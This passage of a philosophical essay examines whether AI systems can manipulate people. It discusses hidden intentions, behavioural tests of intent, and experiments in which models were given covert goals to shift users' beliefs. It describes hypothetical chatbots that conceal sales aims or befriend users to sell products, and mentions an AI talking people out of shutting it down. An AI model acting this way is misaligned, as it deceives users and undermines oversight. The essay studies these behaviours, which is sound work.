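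The conversations help explain the pattern. In the hidden condition with the program, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the target knew or wanted and revealed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, which often ruined its chances of persuading the program. With human targets in the second experiment, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game, yet it persuaded half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that only 2 per cent of those attempts would have persuaded the program.

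Human targets made the persuader's task easier in several ways. They volunteered information that the program would not have disclosed. When two proposals looked equally good, they may have chosen the one the persuader wanted, whereas the program kept its first choice. They still chose sensibly, since in the second experiment they almost never chose worse than the program would have. They were also open to arguments that the program couldn't process. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

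Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 lacks "planning theory of mind", the ability to use an understanding of someone's mental states to plan how to change those states. They acknowledge that poor planning over several steps or an unhelpful target could also explain the result. Their earlier work gives some support to a simpler explanation, that the models don't ask questions unless prompted. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, succeeded in about 20 per cent of hidden games by default. This rose to 60 per cent when Moore and colleagues showed it a transcript of a successful game, and to 80 per cent when they made it choose between asking and revealing on each turn. They ran only 20 games of each variant, but the improvement is large. The model could use information about a target well enough when prompted to collect it.

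These experiments don't show what o3 or any other model intends. They undermine the idea that depth of modelling measures how much influence someone can have, since o3 succeeded without modelling the target's reasoning but failed when it needed a single layer of it. o3 is now well behind the best models, and a newer one might learn to ask the target questions, which would give it another way to persuade people besides those that already work.

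### How many layers people and models can follow

Martin's more elaborate schemes do need nested reasoning from both him and Irene. Estimates of how many levels people can manage vary greatly. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues tested people on stories about what characters think about one another's thoughts, and found that they could succeed at up to seven levels. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* replicated that result with both the original method and a stricter one.

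Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, argue that the usual tests of recursive mindreading are too easy. One true-or-false question in an earlier study nests nine mental states belonging to three housemates who are arranging a shopping trip. A reader who follows only part of the chain can start from either end and stop after one to eight steps, which gives sixteen shortened versions of the question. Fourteen of them have the same answer as the full one. Most people who answer correctly may therefore have followed only part of the chain.

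Wilson and colleagues also point out how quickly the possibilities multiply. With A people, L things that each might believe and R levels, there are

A·L × (A·L − L)^(R−1)

combinations. For two people playing hide-and-seek between two places, that makes 4 combinations at the first level and 64 at the fifth.

They wrote new stories in which the characters' views differ more, so that a partial answer is more likely to be wrong. On questions with five levels, accuracy fell from 80 per cent on the old stories to 17 per cent on the new ones. Moderate bonuses made no difference. In a second study, large bonuses, encouragement to take as long as necessary and help with a strategy raised accuracy from 15 to 45 per cent. So some people can follow five levels, but few would make the effort for an adviser's memo. In economic games, where players profit by predicting one another, people most often reason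 only one or two levels deep.

Tests of language models have had the same weakness. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, reported that GPT-4 matched adults overall. On the hardest questions, which they called sixth-order, it scored 93 per cent and adults 82 per cent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They counted the reader's own mental state as the first order. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, later checked these questions and found that the hardest nest only three or four of the characters' mental states. None required a reader to distinguish more than three events.

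You and colleagues explain the problem with a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake and saw one another watching, a reader need only remember where it went. The question names four layers but depends on a single event. In their own test, every layer depends on a different event. They gave it to four recent models, without asking for extended reasoning, and to twenty people, who couldn't look back at the stories. The percentages of correct answers were:

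| Layers | People | GPT-6 Sol | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 92.0 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 62.0 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 36.0 | 21.9 |

The models did much better when they could reason before answering, averaging about 60 per cent at four layers and 58 per cent at five. When they only had to record who had seen what, and a simple program looked up the answers, the averages rose to 83 and 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score rose from 34 to 92 per cent when it could choose its answer from a list, perhaps because it could eliminate wrong options.

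The comparison with people is rough because few people took part and they had to rely on memory. Even so, current models with time to reason can probably follow more layers than most people do. But all these tests ask for predictions about characters in a story, and o3's failure against the rational program suggests that a model can predict well without knowing how to get the information it needs in a conversation.

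### Whose ability sets the limit

Grice thought that a practical limit might stop the regress, since a speaker can't intend an audience to follow reasoning that he is sure is too hard for them. The limit could be the schemer's or the target's. If Martin and Irene can each handle five nested states, Martin reaches his limit first. He can plan version B, which contains four states, but not version D, which contains six. Irene could follow version D and even the scheme with the second colleague.

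A more capable persuader would remove the limit set by Martin's reasoning, but not the one set by Irene's. Suppose Martin has a language model plan the scheme, and the model can track a dozen nested states without difficulty. It could design a version in which a third colleague exposes the second, but Irene would have to attribute seven states to follow it. If she can manage only five, the scheme won't work on her, and the more accurately the model represents her reasoning, the more reliably it will predict that failure. A more capable persuader may therefore gain a level or two, but schemes deeper than that would require a target who can follow them.

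Telling the target outright what someone thinks another person believes can make the target's task easier. You et al. found that when a story does this for its characters, a single sentence can settle several layers at once. Martin's assistant helps Irene in this way, as Alice's friends helped Bob. Irene still has to understand what she hears and care enough to act on it, so the help raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

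Being unable to follow nested reasoning gives a target little protection. She is safe from schemes that depend on such reasoning, but she is no better at noticing other schemes. Version A only requires her to pick up a magazine, not to attribute anything to Martin, and even a persuader who could plan a dozen layers ahead might well decide to leave the memo there.

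## Applying intention-based definitions to AI systems

Suppose Martin's firm replaces him with a chatbot. The engineers reward it during training whenever a client buys the fund, but they give it no instructions about how to sell. Clients tend to discount an open recommendation, so training steers the chatbot away from making one. It ends up offering a "neutral" comparison of several funds, arranged so that the firm's fund looks best. Irene reads the comparison and buys the fund.

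For Irene this is much like version A of Martin's scheme, in which he left the memo among the magazines. But nobody at the firm planned the comparison. If the chatbot has no intentions either, nobody has hidden one from her, so a definition that requires a hidden intention implies that nobody has manipulated her.

The problem arises when the method of influence comes from the AI system, but not when someone uses the system as a tool. A fraudster who gets a language model to write a message from a "daughter" in trouble, for example, has every intention a definition could require.

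### Manipulation that nobody intended

Klenk discusses two cases in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that aren't manipulation on accounts like Noggle's, which require an intention to trick someone or induce a mistake. In the first, a website owner uses software that shows visitors different versions of a page and automatically keeps whichever sells most. The owner only wants sales, but the winning version may contain a deceptive design. In the second, the manipulative method emerges from the automated behaviour of an AI system.

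A defender of those accounts could call the website owner careless, like a factory owner who pollutes a river without meaning to. That may be true of the owner, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the page.

On Klenk's account, manipulators don't care whether their methods show people reasons. This account can be applied without referring to intentions, by asking what a method is for. If the function of a "watch next" button is to keep people watching, and not to show them a reason to watch, then on Klenk's view the button works manipulatively, whatever its designers intended.

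In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of what machines do, and they develop a view that doesn't require an intention. A blog post about their work, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, uses an example to explain why deleting the intention from an existing definition isn't enough. Someone sets off in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. A definition without intentions has to exclude this case another way, and the post expresses optimism that a revised one can.

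The chatbot in Irene's case makes its comparison because similar comparisons led earlier clients to buy, whereas nothing like this explains the other person's behavior around Daniel. A substitute for intention could therefore start from why a system uses a particular method.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four elements that a definition of manipulation by AI might include, and discuss how to measure each. They don't settle on a single definition.

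The first is an incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. To find incentives, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for a path from the system's actions, through some feature of a person, to the reward. The chatbot has an incentive to change Irene's impression of the fund because a path runs from its message to her impression, then to her purchase and the reward.

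An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also arise without one. A language model that learns to imitate text from the internet may pick up manipulative habits from the people who wrote it, although nobody rewarded the model for influencing anyone.

Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, which they use to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its actions will affect some goal. They stress that this isn't a claim about whether the system has a mind, and that it doesn't excuse the designers. They also admit that researchers disagree about what it takes to understand a system in this way.

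Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Researchers could ask people whether they noticed such attempts, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could also test how well people understand the system, on the assumption that a system can do less covertly if its users understand it.

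The last element is harm. One proposal is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to changes in what people believe or want, one has to know how their beliefs and desires would have changed anyway. For example, someone who reads the news every day changes her beliefs constantly, and is usually better off for it.

Covertness in this sense is weaker than hiding, which requires the target's ignorance to be part of the plan. Carroll and colleagues remark that many AI systems may already be covert because hardly anyone understands them. A film recommender could plan to keep you watching, and you might not know how it does so, even though it would work just as well if you did. It would then have both intent and covertness but no hidden intention, just as the host has none when he switches on a porch light without caring whether his guests realise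 why.

### Inferring an intention from behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a more exact definition of intention, which researchers can test without looking inside a system. Roughly, you intend an outcome if it is your reason for choosing one action over another. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them.

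To state this precisely, let π be the system's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation. Let π′ be another policy that it could have followed, U its reward and E the average it expects. Y is a set of outcomes and W a set of situations. The system intentionally causes the outcomes Y in the situations W if, for some alternative π′,

E[ U | π ] ≤ E[ U | π′, with Y fixed in W as under π ]

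and no smaller set of outcomes or situations would be enough. The left side is what the system expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if someone guaranteed that the outcomes Y would turn out as they do under π. If the guarantee makes the alternative at least as good, those outcomes explain why the system preferred its own policy. Requiring the smallest sets keeps out side effects.

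Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a program that recommends videos. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. They watch whatever suits their taste, but they also watch addictive content whatever their taste. The program earns 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. Suppose it always shows addictive content:

1. Everyone watches, so the program earns 1 on average.
2. If it always showed comedy, only half of the users would watch, and it would earn ½.
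3. Now guarantee that the users who prefer drama will watch whatever it shows. The comedy policy then earns 1 as well, which satisfies the condition.
4. A guarantee that covered only some of those users would leave the comedy policy with less than 1, so no smaller set is enough.

The program therefore intends for users who prefer drama to watch. Comparing its policy with one that always shows drama shows that it also intends for users who prefer comedy to watch. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the program earns its reward but doesn't intend this outcome, because it would have happened whatever the program had shown.

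The program could also earn 1 by showing each user what he likes. The same four steps then apply, so it again intends people to watch. Ward and colleagues call this policy "helpful" and the other "manipulative". To distinguish them, a definition of manipulation would have to add something about how the program gets people to watch.

Researchers usually can't find out what a system expects, so there is also a behavioural version of the definition. Let Γ(M) be the policy that the system adopts in an environment M. The system behaviourally intends Y if it changes its policy when someone fixes Y:

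Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W)

Y and W must again be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always adopts the best policy, no matter how one alters its environment, and abandons an alternative only for a strictly better one.

An experiment with the video game CoinRun illustrates such a test. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program continued to the end of the level, so it had not been going there for the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

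Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but went on hinting if the user suggested an apple. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend the user to say "apple".

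### Whether such a test can find a hidden intention

These outcomes all concern what the user says, not what he realises about GPT-4's aim. But under the definition, an outcome can be anything in the model of the situation, including whether Irene realises that the chatbot is trying to sell her the fund.

Suppose, for simplicity, that clients buy the fund only if they don't realise that the chatbot is trying to sell it to them. An open recommendation makes them realise this, so it earns nothing, while the "neutral" comparison earns 1. If clients were guaranteed not to realise what the chatbot was doing, the open recommendation would also earn 1. So the chatbot intends clients not to realise that it is trying to sell them the fund. It also intends them to buy, since any message would do equally well if they were certain to buy. Together, these two intentions amount to hiding I1, as Martin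 did in version A.

An experimenter could test for this by telling the chatbot that its clients never suspect a sales pitch. If it went back to recommending the fund openly, that would be evidence it had been hiding its aim.

Version B needs another variable for whether Irene realises that she was meant to see what Martin wanted, and each deeper scheme needs one more. The definition can therefore express a hidden intention at any particular level, but a tester will find hidden intentions only at the levels she has thought to include. Leturc and Bonnet's logic has the same limitation, because its agents reason about a finite set of formulas.

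It is less clear that such a test finds an embedded intention in the ordinary sense. Martin has to represent Irene's thoughts to hide his wish from her, but a program that compares web pages doesn't need to represent anyone's thoughts. Suppose a travel site tests two pages on which a box for insurance is already ticked, one in large print and the other in small grey print. The small print sells more insurance because fewer customers notice the box and untick it, so the program keeps that version. If customers were certain to overlook the large print too, the two pages would sell equally well. By the test, the program intended customers not to notice the box, although it only compared two sales figures.

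Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. They think the definition is more suitable for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

One could require an intention to include a representation of the other person, in which case the travel site's program has no intention and the page falls outside an intention-based definition. One could instead require only that the program selected the page because customers overlook the box. This drops the mental part of a hidden intention but keeps an important part of its structure, since the influence depends on the target missing something and the program chose the page for that reason. Daniel's case doesn't have this structure. The stricter requirement seems better for deciding whether anyone deserves blame, and the looser one for deciding whether the site should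 be allowed to use the page.

The behavioural test can also mislead when the guarantee changes more than the outcome. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it complied. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make a bomb, but it may not have identified the explosive until the user named it, or the word may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A chatbot told that clients never suspect anything might also change its behaviour only because the remark sounds like preparation for a fraud.

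### Whether AI systems can be open

Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, addresses the same difficulty in the context of communication. Like Grice, he distinguishes planting a handkerchief for a detective to find from theatrically throwing it down in front of the detective when asked who the murderer is. Bonard counts only the second as genuine communication, because it makes the intention wholly overt.

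He proposes to list the mental capacities that such communication requires and give AI systems the tests that psychologists use for those capacities. If a system performs as people do, that is evidence that it can genuinely communicate. The proposal assumes functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of.

Some philosophers object that a language model's only goal is to produce likely text. Bonard replies that training might give it intermediate goals, such as working out what a writer intends, because this would help it predict what comes next. Nobody can rule out such goals in a large neural network by reading its code, as one can with the 200 lines of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and turned users' remarks back into questions.

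The tests Bonard discusses include attributing false beliefs to characters in stories and working out what people mean beyond what they literally say. If Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet," a competent listener infers that Joe didn't. The mostly poor results he reports date from 2023, and current models do far better. But these tests measure whether a system can recognise other people's intentions, while openness also requires the system to intend that people recognise its own.

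The behavioural definition of intention could help here. Suppose a chatbot warning a user about a drug keeps adding phrases like "I'm telling you this because it matters." A tester could have the user make clear that she knows she is being warned. If the chatbot then dropped those phrases but kept the rest of the warning, that would be some evidence of I2.

If AI systems can't have embedded intentions, they can't hide their aims from Irene, but they also can't mean anything in Grice's sense, which requires I2. So it would be odd to say that a chatbot can't manipulate people because it has no such intentions, and then to describe it as warning or advising them in the full sense.

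### What the experiments measure

Researchers who study manipulation by AI usually leave this question open and measure what they can observe. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". This definition refers both to intention and to what happens to the person's reasoning. The researchers counted manipulative techniques in the model's replies and recorded how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed, rather than measuring either part of the definition.

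They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. In the British finance study, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges before dividing the money again. Afterwards they could stake a small bonus on their strategy. Each study had three groups:

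- One group talked to a model with a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
- Another talked to a model with a covert goal but instructions not to deceive people or invent facts.
- The third read cards with one-sided arguments and didn't talk to a model.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it didn't.

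Using more of these techniques didn't reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On finance, the model with instructions to manipulate was better at strengthening existing beliefs, but no better at reversing beliefs or getting people to stake their bonus. On health, it reversed more beliefs than the other version. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, though the DeepMind researchers didn't correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made.

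The similar results are less surprising if hiding an aim is what matters, because both versions of the model had a goal that participants didn't know about. Martin's memo is entirely true and doesn't appeal to fear or guilt, so it might contain none of the eight techniques. Measuring the effect of hiding the goal would require another group who talked to a model that announced its goal at the start.

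In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) treat the hidden aim as central to manipulation, which they say involves "covert optimization for an undisclosed objective" that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Their framework, PUPPET, also covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities and tailoring messages to them, though an influence need not have all these features. Whether an influence is manipulative is separate from whether it is wrong, so influence with a well-meant hidden aim, like Nadia's, can still be manipulative.

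In their experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question to ask GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, each rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or meant to benefit the user, and replied with or without using personal information about the participant. In the other two, it had no hidden incentive.

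Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but that figure includes the people whose model had no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the effect of hiding one. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are a better indication, and they were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive.

Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. Almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The best was a rating of overall persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14. Language models that read a conversation and predicted the participant's final rating did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46 for the change in belief.

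So manipulative wording is a poor indicator of influence. Influence doesn't reliably indicate manipulation either, since an honest explanation can change someone's mind completely and a devious one can fail. Moore and colleagues found that o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing, which gives more reason to doubt that we can infer a persuader's plan from its success.

It may be easier to recognise a hidden aim than to judge how manipulative a conversation is. In a check on 17 of the PUPPET conversations, two trained raters had an agreement of 0.80 (where 1 is perfect) on how far the model was pursuing a hidden incentive, but only 0.61 on how manipulative it was. With so few conversations, this is only weak evidence.

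In both experiments the researchers supplied the hidden aim, so a definition based on people's intentions can cover these conversations whether or not the model had any. It still can't cover the chatbot at Martin's firm, whose engineers wanted sales but never planned to hide anything.

### The objective or the effect

The European Union's AI Act (2024) deals with such cases by prohibiting manipulative practices that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour. An objective resembles an intention, but a practice can have this effect without anyone intending it. Martin's firm could therefore not defend itself merely by showing that nobody had planned the misleading comparison.

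*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes, however, that Article 5 applies only when a practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". Irene's purchase of a mediocre fund might not qualify. The DeepMind researchers deliberately measured smaller effects, partly because inflicting significant harm on participants would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many individuals could add up to a large one for society.

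A theory of manipulation must also explain what counts as "distorting" people's behaviour, since good advice changes behaviour without distorting it. Noggle's ideals for belief, desire and emotion would be one standard for telling the two apart, and Klenk's requirement that a method reveal reasons would be another.

| | What concerns intentions | What concerns effects | Whether the aim must be hidden |
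|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Intent, understood as planning towards an objective | The person's unawareness, and harm | No, it is enough that the person is unaware |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | The influence is deliberate | Impaired reasoning, and changes in belief and behaviour | No |
| Shen and colleagues | An undisclosed objective | Changes in belief, which they measure separately | The user must not know of it or have reason to suspect it |
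| AI Act | The objective of distorting behaviour | The effect of distorting behaviour, and significant harm | No |

### Advisers who care what people believe

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone can draw a precise line between manipulating people and giving them good counsel. He asks what motives to give a future AI that works somewhat like a human brain, and sets aside today's language models. If someone wants to switch off such an AI, it could disable the switch or talk them out of using it. Most people would object to both, but a good adviser also talks people out of things.

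According to Byrnes, people ordinarily decide whether someone has been manipulated by tracing an action back to whoever wanted it. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the action seems to come from Bob's will rather than yours. Byrnes thinks this relies on a mistaken picture of the will as uncaused, since everyone's wishes depend on their biology and surroundings. He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't.

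Byrnes looks for something more exact but finds problems with each proposal. The AI researcher Max Harms suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for any difference between what a person ends up wanting and what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objects that plain facts can also change what people want, though he later added that he might have overstated the point. Another proposal is to ask whether the AI moves a person towards what she would conclude after unlimited time to reflect, but Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to aim at that.

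A more promising idea is that an AI should give people information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because such an AI would be a useless adviser. Suppose the AI discovers something important and hard to believe. To explain the discovery, it has to notice where its listener is confused and plan how to correct her. It is then trying to change her beliefs in a particular way, and her beliefs affect what she wants.

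Byrnes is right about advisers, but this isn't a problem for an account based on hidden intentions. I1 is an intention to produce a response such as a belief, and anyone who tells someone something in the ordinary way has it. Martin cares just as much about what Irene believes when he hands her the memo as when he hides it among the magazines. The teacher who asks her pupil about £0.35 and £0.40 plans her question around his confusion, and she could tell him so. Byrnes's argument therefore defeats a ban on trying to change people's beliefs, but not a ban on hiding the attempt.

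A ban on hiding wouldn't address all of Byrnes's concerns, though. He worries that an AI might gradually shift what a whole society values, perhaps without intending to. It could do this openly, in conversations that people enjoyed and understood.

### Whether the influence would survive disclosure

The teacher's case suggests a test, which is to ask whether the influence would still work if the target were told how someone is trying to influence her and why. Strawson gave an early version of this idea when he pointed out that people who warn or inform could declare their intentions without defeating their purpose.

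The test gives the right result for every version of Martin's scheme, and nobody has to count his intentions to apply it. Irene wouldn't trust the memo among the magazines if she knew that he had put it there, and she wouldn't be impressed by the sticky note if she knew that he had left it for her to find. Telling her how he is trying to persuade her wouldn't weaken his open recommendation, because she already knows.

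But the explanation has to be complete. In version B, telling Irene that Martin wants her to buy would make no difference, since she has already worked that out. A tester who doesn't know how deep a scheme goes might stop explaining too soon. The tester could avoid this by giving Irene a general warning that anything she thinks she has discovered about Martin's plan may be something he meant her to discover. This warning covers every level, much as "everything about me" covered all that Blackburn's lover wanted his beloved to know.

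With an AI system, one also has to decide what to disclose. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* lists several things that might be hidden from a person, including the outcome someone is aiming at, the psychological mechanism, and how the message was produced. If hiding how a message was produced were enough, any unlabelled AI-written message would be manipulative. It seems more relevant to tell Irene that training favoured the comparison because clients who read it bought the fund without noticing that it was a sales pitch. This explains how the chatbot came to behave as it does, so one can disclose it without deciding whether the chatbot has intentions.

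Shen and colleagues told participants about the hidden incentive after the second belief rating. Experimenters could run the test directly by telling some participants before that rating and measuring how much of the change in belief remains. This comparison would need a control, because people may also revise their answers simply to avoid looking gullible.

The test has faults in both directions. Some harmless influences would fail it, such as the invitation to a surprise party or the tired host's tactful remark. Good medical advice from a chatbot would also fail if the patient rejected it on learning that a machine had written it, even though the fault may lie with the patient's prejudice.

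Other influences would pass the test even though many people call them manipulative. The parent who asks the children about camping could announce exactly what she was doing. Klenk mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which may attract buyers even if they know why he does it. He also mentions the "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and tiresome to cancel. Its customers understand what the company is doing, but cancelling still takes them just as long. The test therefore identifies influence that depends on hiding something, which is only one kind of manipulation.

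Klenk objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden influence. If manipulation ends as soon as the victim notices it, the definition seems to make her responsible for noticing. The disclosure test largely avoids this problem because its result depends on what would happen if she knew, not on whether she has found out. Martin's scheme fails the test even if Irene sees through it.

Byrnes raises a more difficult objection, arguing that the better one can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether her choices are really her own. A system that could predict how Irene would react to any disclosure could choose a method of influence that would still work after she learned of it. It might spend months becoming her favourite companion, until she would buy the fund even after learning that it had done so to sell her the fund. She would pass the test only because the influence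 had already worked on her.

One could reply that the disclosure should come before the influence begins. If someone had told Irene on the first day that the chatbot would befriend her to sell her a fund, she would probably have closed the chat. Her reaction then would be harder to manipulate, but if she has been talking to chatbots every day for years, it may be difficult to identify when the influence began.
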